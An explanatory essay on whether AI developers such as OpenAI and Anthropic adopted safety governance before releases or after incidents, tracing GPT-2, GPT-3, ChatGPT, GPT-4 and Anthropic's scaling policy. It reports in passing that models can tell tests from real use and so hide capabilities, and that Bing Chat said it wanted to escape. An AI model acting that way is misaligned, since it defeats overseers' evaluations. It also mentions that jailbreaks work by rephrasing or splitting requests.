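# Whether AI developers put safety governance in place before deployment or after incidents

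## What it means for safety rules to come first

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build general-purpose AI models, which learn patterns from very large amounts of data and can then write text, program, answer scientific questions and carry out some computer tasks with little supervision. The same abilities can help a person commit fraud, break into a network or look for a way to make a biological weapon. Safety governance is the rules, tests and decision procedures that limit such harm. Developers say they set these rules before they release a powerful system, but critics say developers mostly set them after a release or an accident has shown the need for them.

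Safety governance can come both before deployment and after incidents for the same product. "The rules" include several quite different arrangements, which a developer may adopt years apart, and developers release models in stages, so no single date determines whether the rules came first.

### The governance layers

A governance layer is one kind of safety arrangement, and usage rules are the most familiar kind. A developer's policy might forbid customers to write malware with its model, and a filter that blocks such requests helps enforce the policy. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as filters, monitors and limits on who gets access.

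Developers test a model before release to learn what they need to guard against. They might give it hacking exercises, or ask biologists to try to get dangerous laboratory advice out of it. This kind of adversarial testing is called red-teaming. Developers often report the results in a system card, a document they publish with the model.

A safety framework is a developer's public statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Its thresholds specify which test results oblige the developer to act. The research organisation METR compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Under one threshold in Anthropic's framework at the time, a model required stronger safeguards if it could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological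 or nuclear weapons.

A threshold has little effect unless a designated body has the authority to act on it. At OpenAI, an internal safety advisory group reviews and approves the descriptions of possible harm that the company uses to set its thresholds. Controls on training apply before there is a product. For example, a developer may protect an unfinished model from theft or halt its development. Outside checks are carried out by people who do not work for the developer, such as an auditor who compares the company's conduct with its own framework.

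The law requires some of this. California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. But legal institutions tend not to keep up with technology, which scholars call the "pacing problem". *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) connects this problem with generative AI, many of whose risks became apparent only after wide deployment.

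The layers overlap on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) compares them to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together stop many infections, though none stops them all. A developer that lacks one layer may therefore still have some protection, but one working layer is no evidence that the others exist.

All twelve safety frameworks that METR compared in December 2025 described safeguards for released models. Nine also set capability thresholds, which those of Cohere, Naver and the chipmaker NVIDIA lacked, and eight gave conditions for halting development. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, no developer had a safety framework of any kind; METR dates the first to September 2023. Until then, a chatbot could go on sale with content filters even though no company in the industry had set a capability threshold, so a company citing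 its filters and a critic citing the missing thresholds would both have been accurate.

### From training to mass release

A model acquires dangerous abilities during training. The developer first runs huge amounts of text, images or sound through the model for weeks or months, then refines it by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. New capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, as Bengio and colleagues point out, so the developer may learn of an ability only by testing for it.

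The next stage is internal deployment, in which the developer's own staff and systems use the model, often well before any customer sees it. Outsiders know very little about this stage. Harm is already possible, since a model that can operate computers could operate one it shouldn't before any public launch.

External deployment makes the model available to customers or the public. In a staged release, the developer starts with a limited group, or with an online service it controls, and checks for problems before giving more people access. Release at scale exposes far more people to the model. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If the developer releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, it cannot take the model back.

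Development and deployment overlap in practice because developers keep updating a model after release. They can make it more capable without retraining it from scratch, by connecting it to new tools or giving it more computing time per question. The system they tested before launch may therefore be weaker than the one people are using a year later.

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, builds the stages into its rules, as the passages that METR reproduces make clear. For a model that reaches the "High" threshold, robust safeguards have to be ready before deployment. For one that reaches "Critical", they have to be ready during development, whatever the plans for release. A safeguard that the company finishes on launch day would be on time under the "High" rule and late under the "Critical" one. Each governance layer has a deadline of its own in much the same way:

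| Governance layer | It comes first if it is in force before |
|---|---|
| Usage rules | the first outsider gets access |
| Tests before release | the developer commits itself to a release (or to internal use, where the danger can arise in-house) |
| Published thresholds | a model reaches the ability that the threshold names |
| Deciding body | the first decision that it might have to refuse |
| Controls on training | the training run that produces the ability |
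| Outside checks | the developer acts on its own judgement of the risk |
| Law | the conduct that it governs begins |

### Four dates and three questions

To establish the order of events in a particular case, one needs four dates:

1. when the developer had the capability;
2. when outsiders first faced it;
3. when a failure became known;
4. when the rule or safeguard took effect.

Suppose a company finishes training a model in March that can find flaws in other firms' software. Its engineers use the model from April, fifty customers from June and the public from August. In September a user breaks into a hospital's network with it. If the company's access rule took effect in July, it preceded both the public launch and the break-in, but staff had already had the model for three months and the first customers for one. The company could still truthfully say that it had acted before launch.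 A rule that took effect in October would come after all of these events and be in time only for the next model.

The dates are harder to establish than the example suggests. Usually only the developer knows when its model had a capability, and it may not have tested for that capability until long after the model acquired it. A company can know of a failure for months before the public does. A rule can also be published before it takes effect. For example, the coding company Magic promised in its framework to develop detailed tests for dangerous capabilities before it deployed frontier coding models, so those tests did not yet exist when the framework was written.

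A developer could also set a threshold to fit a model that already exists, so that the rule looks forward-looking but binds nobody. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, guidance that accompanies the EU AI Act, has a provision on this point. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that developers who sign the code must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached.

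A safeguard such as a filter or a test can be in place before deployment and still fail, so its date should be considered together with whether it worked when people were exposed to the risk. Bengio and colleagues report that users can still sometimes get harmful material out of a model by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. They add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected in testing.

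One test of whether safety rules come first is whether they change decisions. If every planned release satisfies a developer's framework, either the developer was careful or the framework requires nothing, and outsiders cannot tell which. There is better evidence from 2025, when several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. These developers changed the terms of release because of test results, without waiting for an attack. Outsiders still depend heavily on the developer's account, because Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for validating, before release, a company's judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable.

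Putting safety rules first also means keeping them when doing so could, for example, delay a launch or send a customer to a rival. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison allow for their own revision. That is sensible while knowledge of the risks is still improving, but it also lets a company drop a commitment without breaking it. A company that moves a threshold while no model is near it has probably learned something. If it makes the change in the month a model reaches the threshold, it should explain why.

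### The Collingridge dilemma

Rules can come late even when everyone means well. The best-known explanation is in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by the British historian of science David Collingridge. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) quotes its central passages. Collingridge reasoned that to avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them and be able to change it. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, when a technology can be controlled, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

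Collingridge used the motor car as an example. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later the harms were obvious, but so much depended on the car that changing it meant changing many other things too. He called this entrenchment.

Collingridge considered better forecasting hopeless, but not control itself. He therefore recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes come to light quickly and cheaply, do little damage and cost little to undo. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with his arguments. They also find other remedies in his work, including keeping several technical options open and managing entrenchment.

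Staged release and iterative deployment are both close in spirit to this advice, while open-weight release is about as far from it as possible. Iterative deployment is OpenAI's policy of releasing successive systems early so that real use shows what needs fixing. A developer that relies on it, however, has accepted in advance that some of its rules will come after people start using the system. Such a developer and its critics agree on the order of events, but they dispute whether the mistakes stayed small and whether the developer corrected them quickly.

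Safety frameworks rely on prediction, which Collingridge advised against. A developer names a harm before it has happened and tests its models for the ability that would cause it. Croy gives some reason to think this is not foolish. He argues that keeping a technology correctable costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend without some ability to predict. In 1908, for example, no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes. He thinks most technologies fall between total ignorance of their consequences and knowledge that comes too late. The electric car was new in 1990, but its consequences were much easier to forecast than those of the petrol car in 1908.

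Successive language models look more like the electric car. A developer could plead ignorance about how people would misuse the first widely used chatbot, but that excuse gets weaker with each similar model. It is also weaker for a developer than for a parliament, because before release the people who know most about an AI model and the people who can most easily change it work for the same company. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, note that Collingridge never made very clear what he meant by "early" and "late", and they object to treating control as a matter only for external actors such as politicians.

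The earliest possible rule is not necessarily the best one. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which can entrench ineffective measures if they act too soon and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Similarly, a developer that fixes its thresholds years ahead may spend its effort testing for the wrong danger.

### Two traps in reading the record

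A rule that appears three weeks after an incident may not have been caused by it. A framework or a new access system can take months to prepare, so the incident may only have moved the announcement forward or changed a paragraph. For example, if an accident had happened after Magic promised to develop tests but before it produced them, the tests would have looked like a reaction to the accident. Better evidence comes from dated records that precede the incident, such as an earlier commitment or a published draft, and from whether the final rule addresses what went wrong. A company's statement after the incident that it had already been working on the matter is weaker evidence.

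The other trap makes developers look worse than they are. A harm that happened leaves victims, news reports and sometimes a court case, whereas a harm that a safeguard prevented leaves little trace, perhaps a line in a log of blocked requests. A history written from incidents will therefore contain too many failures. Yet an absence of incidents is poor evidence that safeguards worked, just as Bengio and colleagues say that red-teaming that finds no risks does not show that the risks are low. The biological safeguards of 2025, for example, may have stopped someone, but it is hard to tell whether the practical difficulty of obtaining a biological weapon would have stopped that person anyway.

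## OpenAI from GPT-2 to its first safety framework, 2019 to 2023

OpenAI built up its safety governance in stages over almost five years. It limited access to GPT-2 in 2019 and began reviewing its customers' products in 2020, but it did not publish capability thresholds until December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release. The governance measures in place at launch varied from one release to the next.

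| Release | In force at launch | Came later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, February 2019 | An access limit on the larger versions | A plan for staged release, with outside research partners (May 2019) |
| GPT-3, June 2020 | An access limit, usage rules and a review of customers' applications | A free content filter and fuller content rules (by November 2021) |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Rules and filters from the GPT-3 service; a joint review board with Microsoft | Published thresholds (December 2023) |
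| GPT-4, March 2023 | Months of tests, some by outside experts; a review by the joint board; a system card | Published thresholds (December 2023) |

### GPT-2 and the nine-month delay

GPT-2 was a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could often continue an opening sentence for several coherent paragraphs, but it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It released a version less than a tenth of that size.

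AI researchers normally shared their models, so OpenAI had to explain its decision to withhold the full version of GPT-2. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam. OpenAI was acting on a forecast, since nobody outside the company had the model yet. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that other groups could build something similar, but hoped the delay would limit how many did so at first and give researchers time to discuss what they should publish.

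OpenAI therefore limited access before any outsider had the full model, but it had not yet set a procedure for lifting the limit. In February it promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. According to MIT Technology Review, it changed its position to a "staged release" in May. That month it published a version with 355 million parameters and shared the larger ones with selected researchers. It released a version with 774 million in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, the company's own report (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), presents staged release as the course OpenAI chose in February, which makes the plan sound older than it was.

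The delay produced mixed findings. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small difference between the last two as a reason to publish the full model. But a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but in August OpenAI had estimated that a detector in real use would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy.

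OpenAI still published the full model, partly because it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Solaiman and colleagues had monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse, but no working code. They thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted much of the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. They also conceded that they could not easily observe state-backed groups, which had the most skill and money. The lack of observed misuse is therefore weak evidence that the danger was small, and it gives even less reason to think the delay prevented harm.

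Withholding GPT-2 was also becoming less useful. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and by November other developers had released larger ones. OpenAI still kept to its timetable so that the field would have one complete example of a staged release.

Reactions were immediately divided. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. Some thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI only wanted publicity. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in the AI magazine The Gradient, defended the company, arguing that researchers have to consider what people will do with the models they release.

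*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) makes a more useful criticism. It accepts that OpenAI was trying to buy time, test for bias and prepare for misuse, but proposes that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, because outside auditors who depend on the developer for access may fear losing it if they report something unflattering. GPT-2 had no such board, so OpenAI chose the testers, judged the results and set the dates itself.

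Staged release also fails if the model leaks before the developer plans to release it. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only as an online service. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the model leaked 12 days later.

### Reviewed access to GPT-3

In June 2020 OpenAI offered its next model, GPT-3, through a private trial of an API rather than as a download. The API let a customer's software send text to the model on OpenAI's computers and receive text back. OpenAI's stated reasons were that the service would earn money for research, let small firms use a model too expensive for them to run, and keep the company in control. OpenAI could cut off an API customer who used GPT-3 for harassment or spam, whereas nobody could withdraw GPT-2 once it had been released.

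OpenAI reviewed each application before the customer could launch it. Reviewers asked who would use the application, how risky it was and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. They paid particular attention to how open-ended the application was. They were more concerned about one that turned any request into unlimited text than one that produced short answers for a person to check.

VentureBeat reported that more than 300 applications were using GPT-3 by March 2021. On 18 November 2021 OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list, letting developers in supported countries start at once. It said progress on safeguards had made this possible. By then it had a free content filter, models that followed instructions more faithfully, and monitoring for misuse, and it still reviewed applications before they went live. It also updated its content rules that day, and it banned all adult material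 because its system could not yet reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones.

In this case, OpenAI added safeguards before widening access, which is the order developers say they follow. Its own review four months later, *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), was more mixed. It reports that staff first regarded GPT-3 as an internal research project and filtered toxic text out of its training data less aggressively than they might have. That omission came before GPT-3 had any customers, and no later usage rule could undo it. The review also reports that OpenAI was slower to respond to kinds of misuse for which it had no clear policy.

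OpenAI wrote its rules early, but partly for the wrong dangers. It had prepared for political disinformation and, once its models could write code, for malware. It then caught hundreds of users attempting a much wider range of misuse, including spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

### The joint safety board and the test in India

Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and uses OpenAI's models in products such as the search engine Bing. In 2021 the two companies set up procedures for a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft described the procedures in a paper for the UK AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The companies agreed on capability thresholds that trigger a review before a model's first release. Staff then prepare a file on how they have identified, measured and reduced the risks, with adversarial tests and outside evaluations where appropriate.

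Microsoft adds that it did this "well ahead of regulation or external commitments". The dates support that, since the deciding body existed at least ten months before ChatGPT. Critics who say that OpenAI had no governance at that point overlook this body. But outsiders cannot tell whether a model should have gone to review, because only the two companies know the threshold.

In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's clearance, according to an April 2026 investigation by *The New Yorker*, summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Tasha McCauley, a member of OpenAI's board of directors, heard about it informally after a directors' meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, said the breach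 was "kind of completely ignored".

Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved GPT-4 but later confirmed it, which establishes that Indian users had access to the model before its launch. The evidence that Microsoft bypassed the board, and of who knew, comes from the magazine's interviews and documents. If the account is right, the rule was in place early enough but failed because one of the two companies could ignore it without any visible consequence.

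### ChatGPT and the directors

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By then the company had two years of work on GPT-3 to draw on, including content rules, filters and tests for harmful output, but it had not said publicly which dangerous abilities would lead it to withhold a model.

OpenAI did not tell its board about the launch of ChatGPT either, according to Helen Toner, who was a director at the time. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said on a podcast in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024). She gave this as one example of Altman withholding information from the board, which dismissed him in November 2023. He returned within a week. Toner also said that he had several times given directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes (PYMNTS).

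In OpenAI's response, Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, said an independent review had found that the old board did not dismiss Altman over product safety or the pace of development. That finding concerns the reasons for the dismissal and does not contradict Toner's account of the launch. Toner was a party to the dispute, so her judgement of Altman's motives deserves some caution, but when the directors heard of ChatGPT is a matter of fact, and she was on the board at the time.

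Executives may have had an innocent reason for not putting ChatGPT before the board. The South China Morning Post recalled that the launch was relatively quiet, and they may have expected little from the product. But expected importance is a poor basis for deciding what directors should see, because it depends on the executives' guess, which in ChatGPT's case would have been badly wrong.

### Bing Chat and the release of GPT-4

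Microsoft opened a preview of its chatbot, Bing Chat, to a limited number of users in February 2023. Bing Chat ran partly on GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. In a long conversation with Kevin Roose, a columnist at *The New York Times*, the chatbot said that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it was in love with him. Fortune (2023) reported that the exchange made the newspaper's front page.

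Before the preview, Microsoft's experts had done numerous rounds of red-teaming, and the company had installed filters and written standing instructions for the model. After the failures, it limited the number of exchanges in a session because long conversations tended to drift. In its paper for the UK summit, the company lists this limit alongside the filters and the gradual release without giving dates, so a reader could easily assume they were all part of the original design.

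OpenAI had also warned Microsoft not to rush out a chatbot built on an unreleased version of GPT-4, because reducing its inaccurate and strange answers might take time, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*. Users in India appear to have run into similar behaviour months before Roose did. Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature there since late 2020, using earlier models, and that the lessons had informed the new Bing. At least some of the Indian complaints may therefore concern a weaker system than GPT-4. Even so, Microsoft had two years of feedback and did not prevent the failure that became famous.

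OpenAI meanwhile prepared GPT-4 more thoroughly than any earlier model. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, and the company tested it and added safeguards until March 2023. It hired about 50 outside academics and experts to attack the model over six months. One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, told the Financial Times that he got GPT-4 to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon (*OpenAI's red team*, 2023). Most of the OpenAI red-teamers who later spoke to Sherwood News thought the company took safety seriously and had a sound process.

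OpenAI tested GPT-4 before releasing it in ChatGPT, but the testing was at best partly complete when Microsoft released the model in Bing. OpenAI had the model in August 2022 and launched it in March 2023. Microsoft's customers were already using it that February, and some in India reportedly in 2022, while the tests were still going on.

The tests also had no published pass mark. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up* objected that leading laboratories were largely free to decide for themselves whether a system like GPT-4 was safe enough for millions of people. In White's case, outsiders could learn that OpenAI had found the problem and reduced it, but not how much dangerous help from GPT-4 would have stopped the release.

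### The argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* defends iterative deployment. The company used to expect a single sudden leap to very powerful AI, which meant practising for it by treating current systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". OpenAI now attributes its initial refusal to release GPT-2 to this belief. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the critic thezvi, quotes an earlier version of the essay that called such caution "disproportionate".

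OpenAI writes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". The company now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, so it sees experience with the present system as the best preparation for the next. It also argues that release gives society time to adapt and lets people enjoy the benefits sooner.

OpenAI at first capped the length of GPT-3's answers because propagandists had previously written long misleading articles by hand. When it let a few customers generate longer texts, it found that the cap had made little difference to how often users broke the rules. It came to suspect that short posts, which make misleading material look popular, were the greater risk. A laboratory test would probably not have shown this, because it depended on what real users wanted to do.

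But OpenAI could learn from the cap only because the failures were visible, small and reversible. The text passed through OpenAI's servers, so the company could count violations. Each additional spam advertisement did little harm, and OpenAI could change the cap or close an account at any time.

The argument is weaker if any of these conditions is missing. Some harms are hard to see. In the same 2022 review, OpenAI admitted that it did not understand its models' net effect on jobs well, and people running a competent influence campaign would try to look like ordinary users. With Bing Chat, the warnings were visible but still did not lead to a sufficient fix. Someone also has to collect the failures and have the authority to delay a launch because of them.

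Other harms are too severe for developers to rely on learning from them. If a user had built White's chemical weapon, improving the filter a week later would not have undone the harm. Some releases also cannot be reversed. OpenAI could impose a Bing-style limit on conversation length overnight in a service it ran itself, but it could not recall the full GPT-2 model after releasing it in November 2019. Even a hosted service becomes harder to withdraw as other businesses build on it, which is the entrenchment that Collingridge described.

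The premise of gradual progress is also open to doubt. A series of models can grow steadily more useful while one particular ability, such as finding flaws in software, appears fairly suddenly. Lessons from the previous model would then address the wrong danger. Bengio and colleagues observe that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably, which is a reason not to rely too much on those lessons.

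Critics also object on principle that the company gets the lessons while the public bears the risk. In February 2023, the Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi said, "You can’t build the perfect product in a lab." The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as an example of what is wrong with testing "in the wild", and contrasts this approach with keeping products in the laboratory until they are safe. The objection applies most clearly to Bing users in India, who reportedly did not know they were testing GPT-4.

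OpenAI answers that it never proposed releasing models without preparation. It tests first, starts with few users and widens access in steps, and in 2022 it noted that this approach may not suit every AI system. It accepts that a future model's risks may outweigh its benefits, and says it might then restrict the model to trusted users or release only things made with the model's help. This addresses much of the objection about large and irreversible harms, but not the complaint that OpenAI alone judges when a model is that dangerous.

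### What the Preparedness Framework added

OpenAI published its first criteria for that judgement, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on 18 December 2023. The framework deals only with catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. It covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act, copy itself or do AI research without people.

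OpenAI rates each danger as low, medium, high or critical. For weapons, for example, a "medium" model gives experts meaningful help. A "high" one would let someone with basic training, such as an introductory university course in biology, create a known threat. A "critical" one would let anybody create one, or help an expert design something far worse.

Each model receives two ratings, one before safeguards and one after. Testers use specially adapted versions without safeguards to find the worst that the model can do, and they repeat the tests whenever effective computing power (which takes account of better methods as well as more chips) more than doubles. Three rules follow from the ratings:

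- OpenAI may release a model only if every danger is at "medium" or below after safeguards.
- It may continue to develop a model only if every danger is at "high" or below after safeguards, a rule that matters for the "critical" models of 2026.
- It must protect a model against theft by the time any danger reaches "high" before safeguards.

The limits on development and the protection against theft went furthest beyond earlier practice. OpenAI's published rules for GPT-3 dealt with what customers did, while the new commitments set conditions on its own research that apply even if it never sells the model. The limit on release is looser than it sounds, since one permitted safeguard is to give a dangerous model only to trusted parties.

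The framework also specified who decides whether a launch is safe. A Preparedness team runs the tests and reports every month, and a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides, and can do so without the group. The board of directors may reverse the decision. The board's power is important because the person with the most to gain from a launch makes the initial decision, but the directors can use their power only if they know what is going on.

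Much of the rest was unfinished. OpenAI called its estimates of the levels "speculative", and it illustrated its scorecard with invented ratings and sentences that had "X%" in place of results. The commentary *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* welcomed the document and called it better than expected, but criticized it for being vague in several places and setting the bar for "critical" too high. The first version contained no real ratings, so outsiders could not use it to check whether OpenAI had rated GPT-4 correctly.

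### Whether the board crisis produced the framework

OpenAI published the framework about a month after the directors dismissed Altman, but work on it had begun before then. Microsoft's paper for the UK summit, which took place at the start of November and before the dismissal, already mentions OpenAI's "in-progress Risk-Informed Development Policy", a name that fits the later document well. OpenAI also presents the framework as one way of keeping the voluntary promises it made in July 2023, and acknowledges that other organisations had already published similar policies. Government pressure and the example of rivals are therefore likelier motives than the dismissal.

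The crisis may still have changed the text. One clause requires that directors receive the relevant documents "without needing to proactively ask", which comes close to remedying Toner's complaint, including what she says went wrong with ChatGPT. An earlier draft would show whether the clause predates the crisis. Without one, the evidence supports only the possibility that the crisis shaped a detail of a rule OpenAI was already writing.

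OpenAI adopted the framework after releasing ChatGPT and GPT-4, but probably before its models posed the dangers the framework names. According to Sherwood News, the company rated its o1 model of September 2024 only "medium" for chemical and biological weapons. If its ratings can be trusted, the rule for models rated "high" seems to have been in place before any model reached that level.

The framework's first chance to constrain a launch came in spring 2024. Some members of the safety team felt pressed to rush the new tests on a model called GPT-4 Omni so that OpenAI could meet a May launch date, according to three people familiar with the matter who spoke anonymously in a report carried by the Sun Journal. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

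## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, took effect on 19 September 2023, three months before OpenAI published its own framework. The policy covered models that could help people make biological weapons, and Anthropic wrote it about twenty months before releasing a model that it thought might do so. This is the clearest case of a developer setting a threshold before its models had the relevant capability. But the policy's central promise, to stop if safeguards fell behind, lasted only until February 2026.

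### How the first policy worked

In 2023 Claude was essentially a chat program. Anthropic expected later models to pose new dangers and wanted rules in place before they appeared. Anthropic (2026) describes the resulting policy as a set of if-then commitments, under which the company would have to adopt stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a given level of ability.

Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Its models at the time fell under ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, help someone create a dangerous weapon, and it required stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the weights, the parameters needed to run a copy of the model. Anthropic specified these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet tell which safeguards models at those levels would need.

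The policy worked in four steps:

1. Anthropic tested its models for dangerous abilities every three months, using tests it had specified in advance.
2. The tests had to leave a sixfold buffer in scale, so that they gave a warning while models were still some way short of the dangerous ability.
3. If a model reached that ability, Anthropic had to apply the ASL-3 safeguards.
4. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could not train or deploy such a model until they were.

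The last step, the promise to pause, was still in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which summarized the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate protection.

Anthropic also promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. For example, ASL-4 tests had to exist by the time Anthropic had an ASL-3 model. If Anthropic kept this promise, the tests for each level would be ready before they were needed.

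In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several small breaches. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and in one risk area Anthropic had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

Version 2.0, which took effect that month, relaxed rules Anthropic had found hard to follow. It lengthened the testing interval to six months because staff had been rushing to meet the old one. Anthropic now had to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, rather than apply fixed tests and a fixed buffer. A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help now led to further testing instead of automatically triggering stronger safeguards. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical commentary,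 objected that the new text covered theft of the weights but no longer covered containment, meaning measures against a model copying itself out. It conceded that the old policy had hardly required containment at ASL-3 either.

Anthropic said that none of its models had reached a harmful threshold at that point, so it was probably correcting a first version of the policy that required more precision than anyone could deliver. Still, where its practice and its policy had diverged, it mostly changed the policy.

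### ASL-3 and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic published its plans for the ASL-3 safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it used them. The main defence against misuse was a set of classifiers, AI programs that read users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous exchanges as they happen. Slower programs would then re-examine conversations for anything the classifiers had missed. Staff would look for new jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its limits, and retrain the classifiers against them. Anthropic could loosen the filters for customers it had vetted.

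To protect its model weights, Anthropic planned to require several people to approve any access to them, to let employees see only what their work required, and to plant fake weights as bait for intruders. It called all these plans non-binding, but their dates are evidence that it was building the safeguards before it had a model that needed them.

That model was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released on 22 May 2025 with ASL-3 in force. Besides the classifiers and security controls, the safeguards came to include a team that tracked attempted misuse, as well as rewards for outsiders who found jailbreaks. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's description of the model as bringing "substantially increased risk in certain parts of the bioweapons acquisition pathway".

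Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was over the threshold. It later explained that its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they end. The company therefore treated the uncertainty as sufficient reason to apply the safeguards.

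The policy changed the terms of a release. A threshold that a developer can't measure precisely is useful only if the developer acts before it is certain the threshold has been crossed, and here Anthropic did. The decision also had a downside for Anthropic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote in a reply that thezvi reproduces in full that the biology filters block so much legitimate research that rivals advertise their more permissive models.

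Anthropic had also changed the policy twice in the eight weeks before the launch. In version 2.1, on 31 March, it withdrew the promise to define each level's tests in advance because, it said, dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. The same version added thresholds beyond ASL-3, including one for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. But when Anthropic released its first ASL-3 model, it had not defined ASL-4 as promised, and in February 2026 it still described the higher levels as largely undefined.

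The other change took effect on 14 May, eight days before the launch. Until then, the only employees that ASL-3 security did not have to protect against were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Version 2.2 extended this exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote. It argued that the danger at this level came from many people using a model without safeguards, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft by one of a few employees.

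That argument is reasonable for biological misuse, but the timing is harder to defend. Anthropic narrowed the standard's requirements about a week before it had to meet them. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company would have met the earlier version, but they could at least see the change and the reason for it in Anthropic's public changelog.

Newman and colleagues saw the release as a sign that models were starting to approach the thresholds companies had set. They objected to letting private firms alone decide what is safe enough, much as the Federation of American Scientists had over GPT-4. Anthropic was unsure about Opus 4 and chose the cautious option, but no one outside the company could have made it do so.

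### Version 3.0 and the end of the pause promise

Anthropic replaced the policy with a complete rewrite on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The ASL-3 protections are among Anthropic's own commitments, but the strong safety arguments for more dangerous models are recommendations for the industry, which Anthropic no longer commits to meeting alone.

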